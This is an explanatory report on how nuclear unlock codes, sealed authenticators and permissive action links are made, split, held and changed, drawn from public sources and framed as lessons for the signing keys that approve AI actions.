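# Custody of nuclear unlock codes, and its lessons for keys that approve AI actions

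## What the codes do and what can go wrong with them

A nuclear unlock code is a secret number that a nuclear weapon, or the equipment that launches it, requires before it will accept a command to arm or fire. Nuclear forces also use other secret codes to show that an order is genuine. Nuclear-armed states differ on who should make all these codes, store them and get them to the right place in time. A similar question arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers can build AI systems that carry out certain actions only after someone approves the action with a signing key, a secret number that produces digital signatures.

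Current nuclear procedures are secret, and the public record is mostly historical and American. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, names the instruction that governs control over the use of nuclear weapons and lists its subjects, but does not print its rules. Outsiders rely on declassified papers, official summaries and interviews with retired officers. They have less information about many other countries, and Narang (2020) notes that analysts often infer a state's command arrangements from its broader nuclear strategy. The American material also varies in quality. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, complained in *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that much of what people know about how a president authorizes a strike comes from sensational accounts, including memoirs.

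### Three things called "launch codes"

Politicians and newspapers often speak of "the nuclear codes". According to Wellerstein (2020), the phrase played a strong rhetorical role in the 2016 US presidential election. It lumps together a card that identifies the president, an authenticator that shows a crew that an order is genuine, and an unlock code that a machine requires.

The president's plastic card, nicknamed the "biscuit", bears a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates each day (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). The officer receiving the president's call uses the code to confirm the caller's identity. The code does not unlock any weapons, and Knight-Boyle calls it a common misconception that the president holds "the nuclear codes". President Kennedy had raised the problem of authentication in early 1962, when he asked what he would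 say to the war room to launch an immediate strike and how the Pentagon could tell that the instruction was authentic (Arms Control Today, 2025).

An authenticator is a secret value that shows that an order, or the person giving it, is genuine. The president's card carries one. Missile and submarine crews keep a different one, called a sealed authenticator, in a safe. Someone must visibly break its cover to read the code inside. The crew compares that code with the one in the incoming order, and if they match, the order came from a command post that has an identical card. Lewis points out in Arms Control Wonk that the crew's code cannot be the same as the president's, because a local commander could then compromise the whole arrangement by opening his own packet.

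An officer who sees that two authenticators differ could still, in principle, carry on, but a missile will not launch without its unlock code, whatever the officer thinks. The president does not have this code either. Blair (2018) wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the Pentagon war room and alternate command centres hold all the codes that go into a launch order.

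Only the president may order a strike, but officers, not the president, hold the code that makes one physically possible. Lewis concludes that the codes alone would not stop a group of senior officials from ordering a launch without the president, though the officials would be exceeding their authority and he considers a conspiracy on that scale virtually unthinkable.

### One order, from president to crew

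If satellites and radars reported missiles heading for the United States, officers would bring the president and his advisers into a conference. He would choose from the strike plans in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide always carries near him. Some analysts estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. A former head of US Strategic Command told Knight-Boyle that the steps would look very similar if the president raised the idea of a strike himself, with no attack under way, though the officers would have time to ask him why.

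The president gives his decision to whoever is able to receive it. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of Strategic Command, the colonel on duty in the Pentagon's command centre and a senior officer aboard an airborne command post. The command centre then challenges the president, and he answers with the code on the card known as the biscuit.

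The command centre then writes an emergency action message, the coded order that directs US nuclear forces to act. It is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, an authenticator, and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Preparing and sending it takes one minute according to Knight-Boyle, and a couple of minutes according to Blair.

In an underground missile post, two officers receive the message, open a safe, take out their sealed authenticator and compare it with the message. If they match, the officers set the missiles to the strike plan, enter the unlock code from the message, and turn their launch keys together at the set time. Five such crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and the keys of two crews are enough to launch, so three crews could refuse without preventing it. The missiles could launch within about two minutes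 of the order's arrival, while submarines would need about 15 minutes. Submarine and bomber crews also depend on a code from outside, according to the Department of Defense.

Only the command centre verifies the president's identity before the crew checks the codes in the message. Blair notes that when the codes match, crews assume the order came from the president, even though the command centres hold every code in it. A false order written inside a command centre would therefore pass the crew's check.

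### Locks in the weapon and locks on the launch equipment

Unlock codes differ in where the lock is. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into the nuclear weapon itself, while a launch-enable code works on the missile or the launch equipment. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004), a message to a cryptography mailing list, explains what each one protects.

The lock on the launch equipment would not stop thieves who broke into a missile silo and detached the warhead, because they would not be trying to launch anything. Safety devices would still be an obstacle, such as sensors that respond only to the acceleration and free fall of a real flight. But those signals come from outside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, and Bellovin presumed that someone could fake them. A PAL sits inside the barrier. A disloyal crew with a working missile could not launch it without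 the launch-enable code. If a PAL were the only lock, they could launch the missile, but the warhead would not detonate.

People easily confuse the two. The Department of Defense defines a PAL as a device "included in or attached to a nuclear weapon system" that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a code, and this definition is loose enough to cover both. Bellovin was writing to correct a similar confusion in the often-repeated claim that the launch codes for American Minuteman missiles were once all zeros.

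Accounts also disagree about whom American leaders wanted the PAL to stop. Bellovin says it was meant to stop anyone who physically captured a weapon, whether an unstable ally or a Soviet army overrunning West Germany, and that the locks had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, the government justified the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, but worries about a rogue officer topped the list drawn up by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Bellovin's summary is probably too strong, because his own message mentions the fear that a junior officer might fire in desperation and adds that PALs solved that problem too. Whatever the motive, a lock inside the weapon stops a thief and a desperate junior officer equally well, provided that neither has the code.

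### Two opposed failures

Custody fails if someone uses a weapon without authority or if a weapon stays locked after a legitimate order. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave this problem its usual name, the "always/never" dilemma. Weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise.

An article in War on the Rocks explains that governments think deterrence depends on certain retaliation, even after a surprise attack. They therefore see a weapon that stays locked as a problem, though a civilian might welcome it. From the late 1970s, American planners worried about a Soviet strike that would kill the national leadership and leave the arsenal "intact but useless", as *Nuclear Command and Control* puts it. An enemy who believed this was possible would have a reason to strike first.

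A hospital ward has the same difficulty with its morphine cupboard. Say that colleagues can find any given nurse in time on nine nights out of ten, and that one nurse in a hundred would steal. With one lock and one key, the patient gets the drug 90% of the time and the risk of a thief holding the key is 1%. Give a second nurse a copy, and the chance that at least one of them is at hand rises to 99%, while the risk that at least one is a thief rises to about 2%. Or fit a second lock, and give the second nurse the only key to it. Now a theft needs two thieves, which is one chance in 10,000, but the patient gets the morphine only 81% of the time, because both nurses have to be there. (The sums assume that one nurse's absence or dishonesty has no bearing on the other's.)

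Better equipment can reduce one risk without raising the other. A pager would make the nurses easier to find but wouldn't help a thief. Harvey describes how the American command system likewise tries to keep two survivable, physically separate communication links between the president and the forces. But if the equipment stays the same, moving a code or a key usually reduces one risk and raises the other. In Arms Control Wonk, Lewis gives the example of an official committee that recommended after the Cold War that Strategic Command, rather than the submarine's commander, hold the combination to a safe aboard each Trident submarine. This made an unauthorized launch harder but left the commander more dependent on his radio. The committee described assured use and the prevention of unauthorized use as "sometimes competing objectives".

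### Watching each other and knowing only a part

Two-person control forbids anyone from being alone with an object or carrying out a step alone. The American version for nuclear weapons requires at least two people who have passed a reliability screening and who know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule doesn't limit what they know. Two officers who watch each other open a safe may both read the whole code, and either could write it down that evening. A missile crew is in this position as soon as the emergency action message arrives, though by then the code needs to stay secret for only a few more minutes.

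Under split knowledge, each person knows only part of a code. If a twelve-digit code is cut in half, somebody who knows one half has only a million combinations left to try, instead of a trillion. A better way is to give each person a twelve-digit number, one of them chosen at random, so that the two add up to the code (digit by digit, dropping any carries). Either number alone then reveals nothing about the code. But losing either number loses the code, so designers turned to threshold schemes, in which any group of holders of an agreed size can recover it. Split knowledge also does not by itself make the holders watch each other, so two people could enter their parts an hour apart, each unobserved.

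Adding inspectors protects less than multiplying their error rates suggests. If one inspector misses an error one time in ten, multiplication implies that five would all miss it once in 100,000. *Nuclear Command and Control* contrasts this with a 2007 incident in which the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours. Crews had loaded them, on cruise missiles, onto an aircraft bound from North Dakota to Louisiana. Storage handlers, ground crew, a driver, a control centre and the navigator each had a check to make, and every check failed. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist.

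### Signing keys

A signing key is one of a pair of mathematically linked numbers. Its holder keeps it secret and publishes the other. A computer uses the signing key to calculate a signature for a message, and anyone with the public number can check that the signature belongs to exactly that message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. Calculating the signing key from the public number is not feasible in practice. With a sealed authenticator, by contrast, the person who checks the code has a copy of it and could use that copy to forge an order. Designers of seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban chose digital signatures partly because the two sides had no third party that both trusted. The sensor package had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it, so that neither could later disown a reading by saying that a defecting official had forged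 it. A signature proves that someone used the key, but not who used it or whether they understood what they were signing. If engineers build a machine or an AI system to act only on a correctly signed command, the signing key serves as both authenticator and unlock code.

### Who should hold the code

There are three main views of custody. The first is that central command should hold the unlock code and send it to the crew only with the order, as the United States does with its land-based missiles. The second is that the crew should already have everything it needs to fire, as on British submarines, where the officers control safes containing the arming material and a letter from the prime minister. The third is that several people should each hold part of the code, so that an agreed number of them can use it together but no one can use it alone.

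## Authenticators: proving that an order is genuine

Wherever a country keeps its unlock codes, the people who use them must be able to tell a real order from a forged one. A crew in an underground post cannot see who is giving the order, and an enemy or a disloyal officer might send a false message on the right radio channel. Nuclear forces therefore give the sender and the receiver matching secrets long before there is an order to send.

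### A secret under a seal

Suppose a trusted office prints the random value Q7XM4T on two cards and seals each in an opaque cover. One card goes to a command post and the other to a crew. The command post later copies the value into an order. If the value in the order matches the crew's card, whoever wrote the order had seen one of the two cards or had a source in the office that printed them.

Crews hold more than one card, so the message also has to identify the one to open. *Nuclear Nike Launch Authentication Procedures* (DeCosta and Federico, 2016) describes how this worked in the US Navy and Army. It is a web page of veterans' letters, written from memory without supporting documents. Federico, a retired Army warrant officer, remembers that troops called the cards "cookies" and that a string of characters from headquarters identified the right one. DeCosta was a mission commander on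 the Navy's P-3 patrol aircraft, which could carry a nuclear depth bomb. He says the crew snapped a card in half and pulled out a slip of paper, as if opening a fortune cookie.

The cover shows whether someone has read a card early, but it can't stop them from reading it. If all of a crew's cards are whole at the morning inspection, nobody at that end has read one. But an officer who snaps a card at midnight knows its value, and until his colleagues next check the cards, he could compose a false order that his partner would accept. An intact cover also gives no evidence about whether somebody made a copy at the printing office or broke a card at the other end.

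A seal's usefulness therefore depends on how often people inspect it. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) sets a routine for the seals on launch panels and related equipment, which have the same weakness. Two people must fit the seals, and two people must inspect them at each crew change, or every 24 hours if the same crew stays on. If the seals on a panel are broken or doubtful, two people must keep control of it until someone restores or replaces them, and the Air Force investigates. A new cover would not help with an opened card, because the card's value is no longer secret. Both ends would need a new card.

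### Guessing an order and altering one

*Nuclear Command and Control* gives a small example in which the proof is part of the order. A commander and a subordinate agree that every order will be a number from 000 to 999. The only possible orders are "Attack Russia" and "Attack China". Even numbers stand for one and odd numbers for the other, and the assignment is secret. An order is genuine only if dividing its number by 337 leaves a particular remainder, which is also secret.

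Suppose even numbers mean Russia and the remainder is 12. Only three numbers in the range leave that remainder: 012, 349 and 686. The commander can therefore order an attack on Russia by sending 012 or 686, or on China by sending 349.

Suppose an enemy has taken over the radio link. He knows the method but neither of the secrets, so he has to guess. Division by 337 can leave 337 different remainders, and if the commander picked one at random, any number the enemy sends has one chance in 337 of passing. He also can't tell which attack he is ordering, so his chance of ordering a particular one is one in 674.

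The enemy's position is much better once he has seen a valid order. If he intercepts 012, understands that it means Russia, and stops it from arriving, he can add 337 and send 349 instead. Adding 337 leaves the remainder unchanged, but because 337 is odd, it turns an even number into an odd one, so the subordinate attacks China. (If the commander had sent 686, the enemy would subtract 337 and also get 349.) This forgery works every time, and the enemy doesn't have to calculate the remainder. *Nuclear Command and Control* calls forging an order without having seen a real one "impersonation" and altering a real one "substitution".

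The commander and the subordinate should also use their secrets only once. An enemy who overhears 012 can divide it by 337 and learn the remainder, and if he then sees an attack on Russia, he learns what even numbers mean. If the commander reused the secrets for his next order, the enemy could forge it. If the secrets are new each time, what the enemy has learned is useless. A sealed card should also be used only once, because anyone listening may have its value after it is sent by radio.

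Using the secrets only once does not prevent substitution, however, because the enemy needed only the one message that he altered. The commander could prevent it by choosing a separate remainder for each order, say 12 for Russia and 205 for China. Then the enemy could learn nothing from 012 about the remainder for China, and would again have one chance in 337 of guessing it. Separate remainders make the secret longer, so there is more to make, deliver and guard. Designers of such codes look for the shortest secret that keeps the risk of deception below a chosen limit.

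A one-in-337 chance of guessing correctly would be far too high for a real weapon, but adding a few characters reduces it quickly. Six random letters can form about 309 million different values. More computing power wouldn't help the enemy, because every value is equally likely until he sees the real one. Digital signatures lack this protection because they rely on a calculation that is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. Banks had used a similar idea, called test keys, to protect money transfers by telegraph.

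The check that the veterans describe is cruder than the one in the example, because the crew only compares characters and does no arithmetic on the text of the order. A match proves that the sender had access to a card, but it does not tie the value to a particular target or launch time. Someone who could delay a genuine order might in principle move its value to different instructions. Blair wrote for the Arms Control Association that the command centre would transmit the order directly to the crews over several channels, so the attacker would have to do this on several channels at once. Encrypting the whole message would be another defence. How much American forces rely on either defence is not public.

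### The machines at Fort Meade

Matching cards must come from a maker that both ends trust. In the United States this is the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes the government's codes and intercepts foreign communications. Outsiders knew very little about the work until October 2022, when the agency's museum at Fort Meade, Maryland, reopened with some of the retired equipment on display. NPR's *The revamped NSA museum opens with displays of former nuke secrets* reports that one exhibit, a DEC Alpha computer server, generated the codes that verify a president's command as well as codes for particular weapons. Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that he was shocked to see it there, because the government had always been so uncomfortable about sharing this kind of information.

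A second machine, the MP37, produced the cards. The museum's director, Vince Houghton, said that people had to pass 15 security checkpoints to reach it. According to Roadside America's travel guide entry *National Cryptologic Museum*, a rotating red light on top warned operators to keep their hands out of the mechanism.

It is less clear whose cards the MP37 made. McLaughlin (2022), in *The National Security Agency revamps its museum revealing secrets*, says that it made the "biscuit", the president's card. But in the same broadcast Houghton calls the equipment "the sealed authenticator system" and talks about the cards in silos, submarines and bombers, which are the crews' cards. Most likely, the MP37 made both kinds and people at the agency used "biscuit" loosely.

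The dates are also unclear. NPR reports that the exhibits were in service from the 1980s until a couple of years before the museum reopened, and Vice quotes Houghton giving the same dates to the Wall Street Journal. But Vice also says the DEC Alpha was introduced in 1992, so that computer cannot have generated codes in the 1980s. Houghton was speaking of the servers and machines as a group, and presumably an older computer did the work first. The end date is more certain. Houghton said that the country's whole code system went through a "dramatic change" in technology while the pandemic kept the museum closed. An NSA spokesman told Vice that the staff had chosen some of the exhibits about two years before the display, which suggests that the machines went out of use in about 2020.

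The NSA's role is unusually sensitive because whoever makes a pair of matching cards could copy both, and a copy made before sealing would leave every cover intact. Under an older rule on critical components, the U.S. Air Force also accepted the NSA's own assurance about its hardware and software for nuclear weapons and required no further design certification.

The glossary entry *positive control material*, from the US standards institute NIST, groups sealed authenticator systems with permissive action links and coded switches. The U.S. Department of Defense (2015) also assigns duties to organizations involved with this material in its manual on the reliability of nuclear personnel. An authenticator can't unlock a weapon, but someone who stole one could use it to persuade a crew to use an unlock code, so it makes sense to guard authenticators and unlock codes in much the same way.

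### The president's card

The president proves his identity in conversation. The command centre's challenge is reportedly two letters in the phonetic alphabet, and Blair estimated that the whole check would take a few seconds. If the challenge changes each time, someone who overheard an earlier exchange gains nothing by repeating the old reply. A submarine crew may only be able to listen, because a transmission could give away its position, so an order to the crew has to include the proof that it is genuine.

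Vice describes the card as laminated and covered with a meaningless string of letters and numbers, with the real code somewhere among them, so the president has to know where to look. A thief who didn't know would have to guess which characters counted, and then get himself accepted on the president's line. But a president who forgot the place under stress couldn't give the code either, even with the card in hand.

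It is uncertain how often the NSA makes a new card. Vice says that it prints one every day. That is hard to reconcile with a press report, repeated by Knight-Boyle, that President Clinton once lost his codes for months. If an aide had brought him a new card each morning, losing one would have mattered for a day at most. The practice may have changed since the 1990s, or a single card may have carried the codes for many days. The story about Clinton could also be exaggerated. On this evidence, daily production is plausible for recent years but doubtful for his presidency.

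### Two locks and two officers

The crew keeps its cards in a safe that neither officer can open alone. *MAF life*, a 2015 photograph from Air Force Global Strike Command, shows such a safe, with two locks, in a control centre near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. According to the caption, the safe contains launch authorization codes and both officers must unlock it.

*Behind Blast Doors*, by Wilderman, a retired Air Force major, describes how a crew took charge of one of these safes during the Cold War. It follows a 24-hour shift at Delta-01, a launch post in South Dakota that is now a museum. Crews often stopped for breakfast on the long drive from base, but not when they were armed and carrying sealed authenticators or launch panels. At the post, the incoming commander had to authenticate himself by telephone before the crew below would let him into the lift. The outgoing crew then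 took its own locks off the red box, and the officers carefully inventoried the documents and launch keys. An officer worked about 300 of these shifts in four years, with a handover at each end, so he would have done the inventory some 600 times.

The two locks provide protection that the seal cannot. An officer who wants to read a card without authorization needs his partner's help, or needs the partner to fall asleep while the safe is open. To address the second possibility, the Air Force's current rules let one officer at a time sleep on duty, but require both to be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act whenever the authenticator container is unlocked with the cards inside. Both must also be awake if there is a possible code compromise, or if an outsider other than certain senior commanders is in the room.

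Accounts differ on when the crew opened the safe. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* says the officers verified the message first, then unlocked the red safe, which contained the two launch keys. Wilderman says the red box held both documents and keys, and the Air Force caption says the safe held codes. If the authenticators were also in the safe, the officers would have had to open it before they could verify the message. The Park Service text is a short summary for visitors and may have simplified the order of events, or the authenticators may have been kept in a separate container. Officers who open a shared safe to check a message have the launch keys within reach before they know the order is real.

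Both officers then check the order. DeCosta recalls that on his aircraft the navigator and the co-pilot each held the key to one of two padlocks on a metal box. They listened to the same radio frequencies, and a particular group of letters signaled that the authenticating message would follow. Both men wrote the message down and compared it with the slips from the broken cards. Having both men do this catches copying errors and stops either from announcing a match that the other hasn't seen. In a timeline from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, the missile crew has only two minutes to authenticate the order and to aim and unlock the missiles.

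The Air Force's published instruction requires both officers to authenticate an order before they enable or launch a missile. If a squadron is preparing to launch from a single control centre, four officers share the room and both crews must authenticate. The instruction also applies in wartime. Commanders may depart from many of its rules in an emergency, but they may never use a nuclear weapon without a valid, properly authenticated order. The exception for emergencies has limits. Under a 2013 Air Force rule quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, a war exercise did not count as an emergency that justified breaking two-person control. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced Instruction 91-104.

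DeCosta wrote his letter because he disagreed with a volunteer at a restored base near San Francisco about who authenticated orders for the Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. The volunteer had told him that a command centre elsewhere authenticated the orders and then told the missile crews to fire, so the crews did no checking themselves. DeCosta found this very hard to believe, since it contradicted everything the Navy had taught him. Federico's recollections support him, at least for American units in Europe, where an officer and a sergeant opened the two sides of the safe and both verified the card. A third veteran, Charles Everett, remembered a similar safe at a Nike site in Germany in the 1980s, with two combinations and one man for each.

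If the volunteer was right, anyone who could imitate the command centre could have given those crews a false order. In Federico's account, orders passed through at least two headquarters in Europe before reaching the men with the missiles. When the crew opens its own card, a headquarters along the way can delay or garble an order, but it cannot invent one unless it has a matching card.

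## How unlock codes were made, divided and changed

Unlike an authenticator, which only has to match its twin in another safe, an unlock code also has to be inside a weapon or its launch equipment. Somebody has to install it, and technicians must later repair that equipment without learning how to arm the weapon. In the United States, this work began with combination locks that people dialled by hand. Missile crews now send new codes to the silos from their underground posts.

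### Two digits each

The first coded locks on American nuclear weapons were mechanical. Depending on the weapon, the lock blocked the space into which firing components had to go, interrupted an electrical circuit, or kept people away from the arming mechanism. The earliest had three digits. Later ones had four, so that two people could each know half of the combination. (Some models reportedly had five.)

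A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations. If one officer knows the first two digits and another knows the last two, each has only 100 left to try. If each try takes ten seconds, a stranger would need almost 28 hours to try every combination, but an officer who knew half the digits would need less than 17 minutes. Splitting the combination was therefore useful only if two-person control also kept each officer from being alone with the weapon for that long.

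Lengthening the code to eight digits would leave an officer who knew half of it with 10,000 combinations to try, but *Nuclear Command and Control* treats the doubled length as a drawback of cutting a code in half. Splitting the code into two random numbers that add up to it would avoid the extra length. On a simple dial, however, somebody would have to add the numbers and would then know the whole code. With a four-digit code cut in half, each officer can dial his own two digits while the other looks away.

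Engineers fitted mechanical locks to artillery shells, demolition charges and the Nike Hercules missile, among other weapons. Work on permissive action links (PALs) started in about 1961, but twenty years later about half of the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit mechanical locks.

### Longer codes, and more of them

The newer PALs were electromechanical switches, and the latest contain microprocessors. The government sorts PALs into categories that differ in how many codes a weapon accepts and how people enter them.

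| Lock | Codes | How people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | One, of three to five digits | Two people can each dial half |
| Category A | One, usually given as four digits | A crew plugs a portable device into a missile's warhead |
| Category B | One, of four digits | An aircrew can unlock a bomb from the cockpit |
| Category D | Six, of six digits each | One transmission can unlock a chosen group of weapons |
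| Category F | Several, of twelve digits | Much as in category D |

Every extra valid code gives a guesser another chance, and longer codes partly make up for this. One guess at a single four-digit code succeeds one time in 10,000. If the lock accepted six such codes, the chance would rise to about one in 1,700. With six six-digit codes, it would be about one in 167,000.

The newer weapons also permanently disable themselves after too many wrong entries, as Bellovin (2004) explained in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. A dishonest officer who holds half of a six-digit code has 1,000 combinations left to try. If the weapon allowed ten tries, he would have only one chance in a hundred of finding the right one before disabling it. But a frightened crew that kept mistyping a genuine code would disable the weapon too.

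According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the American weapons laboratories found that people could not use passwords longer than twelve digits under battlefield conditions. Category F codes are twelve digits long.

Commanders wanted several codes per weapon so they could release some weapons and keep the rest locked. After President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962, planners proposed a "universal unlock" message that only the president or his legal successors could give. This suited a policy of massive retaliation, under which the president would release everything or nothing. When the policy changed to a measured response in the 1960s and 1970s, the president needed to be able to release, for example, all the nuclear artillery in Germany and nothing else.

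A weapon with several codes can belong to several groups. An artillery shell in Bavaria might accept one code shared with every American weapon in Europe, another shared with all the artillery in Germany, and a third shared only with its own battalion's shells. If the president sent the second code, it would unlock the shell but not a bomb in Italy.

The size of a group also determines how many weapons a leaked code exposes. The United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons with NATO commands in the early 1960s. A single twelve-digit code for all of them would be quick to send, but anyone who learned it could unlock any weapon they reached. If each weapon had its own code, a leaked code would expose only one weapon, but releasing all of them would require sending 84,000 digits, perhaps over damaged radio links. With groups of 50, a full release would require 140 codes, and a leaked code would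 expose 50 weapons.

Land-based missiles seem to have a similar arrangement. The U.S. Air Force's current missile safety rules refer separately to "worldwide unlock values" and "secure selective unlock values" but define neither term.

PALs also respond to codes that do not arm the weapon. Bellovin lists codes for disarming it, testing it and giving it a new key. Some weapons accept a training code, which produces a realistic response in an exercise but leaves the weapon locked.

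### What the technician may learn

In the early 1960s, engineers were developing a lock deep inside nuclear weapons that opened when it received a secret code. The main difficulty was maintenance, because a technician who exposed the lock to replace its power supply might discover the code. If every weapon had the same code, he could then unlock them all. Giving each small batch of weapons its own code limited the loss to that batch. But the president would still send a single order, so some process had to turn it into the right code for each batch without letting anyone use a batch's code to work out the president's.

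A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. Suppose the master code is 7316. To make the code for weapon 21, headquarters joins the two numbers to make 731621, squares it to get 535,269,287,641, and keeps the middle four digits, 6928. The same steps for weapon 22 give 7075. A technician who learns 6928 can't reverse the calculation, because headquarters threw away the other eight digits.

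He could, however, try all 10,000 possible master codes and note which ones produce 6928. Only a few would, and he could probably identify the right one by checking them against the code of a second weapon. A real system therefore needs a stronger calculation and a much longer master code. Even twelve digits would be too few if the technician knew the method, since a computer testing a million codes a second would try them all in less than twelve days. A master code long enough to be safe against such a search is too long for a soldier to type reliably, so a machine has to handle it.

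It is not clear how American weapons solve this. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that they now use public-key cryptography, the family of methods that includes digital signatures. In 2004, Bellovin had found no hint of it in PALs. He pointed out that no known public-key system is secure with keys as short as six or twelve digits, and he knew only of a prototype from the late 1980s that the government did not deploy. The two accounts are compatible if the public-key calculation happens in the equipment that handles the codes, while the weapon still accepts a short number. The technology may also have changed in the roughly sixteen years between Bellovin's slides and the textbook.

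Before technicians work on a modern weapon, they must switch off its tamper protection with an unlock code separate from the one for firing. The devices that store these codes have protection similar to the weapons' own.

A false alarm creates much the same problem as a repair. If a president releases some weapons in a crisis and then stands them down, the people who handled the order may know codes that still work. Designers therefore made PALs that could take new codes in the field.

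### Recoding without seeing the code

Changing a code in the field means getting the new one into the weapon. Bellovin noted that sending a key in readable form is very much against NSA practice. A PAL could generate its own code instead, but it would have to send that code to the right place and nowhere else.

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the PALs, built the Code Management System to deal with this. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* dates the project's start to 1995 and its eventual development plan to 1997. The military was then using a mixture of code equipment that had accumulated over 30 to 40 years and was becoming hard to maintain. The new system began operating for American weapons in Europe on 30 November, probably in 2001 or 2002, since Sandia expected to equip the remaining users by the end of 2003 or early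 2004.

The field equipment, which includes a cryptographic processor, fits into a kit the size of a small suitcase. Headquarters and bases use the system to plan, store, track and change codes. With a modification to the B61 bomb, it lets a team change the weapon's codes in fully encrypted form. Sandia Lab News says "PAL data are never exposed" during the change.

The laboratory also mentions "no-knowledge systems", in which the people doing the work never see the code. The kit passes an encrypted code to the weapon, and the team learns only that the change succeeded. This is stricter than split knowledge, where two officers who each know half of a code can conspire to combine the halves.

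They do handle the equipment, though. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Glossary of Nuclear Weapons Materiel and Related Terms* defines "access" to nuclear code equipment as being close enough to damage it, tamper with it or plant in it an unauthorized device that might compromise operational codes. So the military still has to control who gets near a kit, even if nobody can read a code from its screen.

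The Code Management System still appears to be in service, since the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Maintenance* (2025) mentions it by name. The document makes one office responsible for developing, buying and supporting use-control equipment.

Designers also had to consider what an enemy might recover from a wrecked device. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a control device, carried on American airborne command posts, that would blow itself up to protect its secrets. In tests, chip fragments one millimetre across survived the blast. Programmers then rewrote the software to store all key material as two components more than a millimetre apart on the chip, so that no fragment of that size could contain both. The book does not specify whether the components were two halves of the key or two numbers that added up to it.

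### Inside a missile base's codes unit

The U.S. Army once had nuclear weapons in Europe, and PAL teams to handle their codes. Those teams no longer exist, because a presidential initiative of September 1991 removed the Army's nuclear weapons, according to its manual on nuclear operations, though the Army still nominates nuclear targets. The Air Force has published much more about the units that look after codes for its land-based missiles. Most of these codes are not strictly PAL codes, because they work on the missile and its launch equipment.

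Malmstrom Air Force Base's *341st OSS* describes the codes unit at the Montana base. The unit's nine officers, five enlisted members and three civilians worked in two 12-hour shifts. In the morning they issued code components to the maintenance teams going out to the silos. In the evening they took the components back, verified them and checked the paperwork. Everyone who handled a code had three days of training and then a refresher every month.

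Nuclear codes are often physical objects. The base's article describes them as encrypted pieces of equipment that fit into the Minuteman III missile system. Park's *The Code to Nuclear Security* adds that an object can store a code in analogue form, and quotes an officer who said the unit still used some equipment from the 1960s. Besides launch codes, the unit looks after communication codes and inhibit codes, which let another crew block a launch.

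Accounts of who makes the codes differ. The Malmstrom article says they come from the NSA, while Park writes that the unit receives them from US Strategic Command but also quotes a sergeant who says "we generate" them. The safety rules suggest that these statements describe different steps. A computer at Strategic Command processes the data for each squadron of missiles, and a computer at the base uses the result to prepare the coded equipment. So the NSA probably supplies the secret material, Strategic Command processes it, and the base puts it into a form that a missile can accept.

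An officer at Malmstrom said that "no one is allowed to have access to a complete code". The Air Force's rules extend this to whole teams. No person, courier team or installation team may hold, at the same time, a combination of codes or coding devices that reveals what someone would need to enable or launch a nuclear weapon. Ordinary two-person control fails if both people are dishonest, but under this rule two dishonest couriers would still need help from outside their team. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) had almost the same rule, but mentioned only launching.

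The 1996 version required two people to control any device that contained operational code data until someone overwrote, replaced or destroyed the data. The current version requires this only for devices that contain unencrypted data, probably because encryption has improved.

The rules also require the base's computer to verify check numbers from Strategic Command's computer before the base uses a squadron's data. A check number is a short result calculated from a long string of data, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters the data. The base's computer also calculates the number that each missile's guidance computer should produce from its own memory. Anyone who has seen that number must stay out of the silo until the missile's computer has produced it and someone has verified it, probably because a saboteur who knew the number could alter the memory and then supply the expected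 answer himself.

A maintenance team may not install the warhead section until the missile contains an operational code and has returned a valid verification number. When taking the missile out of service, the team must remove or electrically isolate the warhead section before removing the code.

Some restrictions depend on what a person knows. Anyone who has had access to the current code values, or to the code computers while the computers were preparing the current data, needs an escort to enter a control centre or silo that contains operational codes. A crew may admit certain senior commanders while one officer sleeps, but not if those commanders know the current unlock values.

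### The yearly change

The Air Force replaces the missile codes every year. Besides unlock codes, these include codes that let the control centres and silos communicate securely, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Code change bolsters ICBM security*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance* reports that, for each missile, teams had to change one set of codes at the control centre and another at the missile.

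Each silo has its own code, so for decades somebody had to visit every silo to change the codes. Post's *90 MXG completes ICU II* describes how a wing with 150 missiles did this at ten silos a day, taking a week for each squadron of 50. Ten teams opened and prepared the sites, four changed the codes, ten provided security, and two courier teams brought newly coded equipment and took the old equipment back to base. By these figures, changing a squadron's codes took between 72 and 86 people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* reported that opening and closing a site at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota could take up to 20 hours.

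The devices that carried the data added to the labour. An older loader held the data for only one silo, so a team might need 50 of them for a complete change. Airforce Technology reported that a newer unit could store as much as 12 of the old ones. Teams had less to carry, but a thief who took a newer unit could get the data for a dozen silos, so the Air Force would depend more on the encryption.

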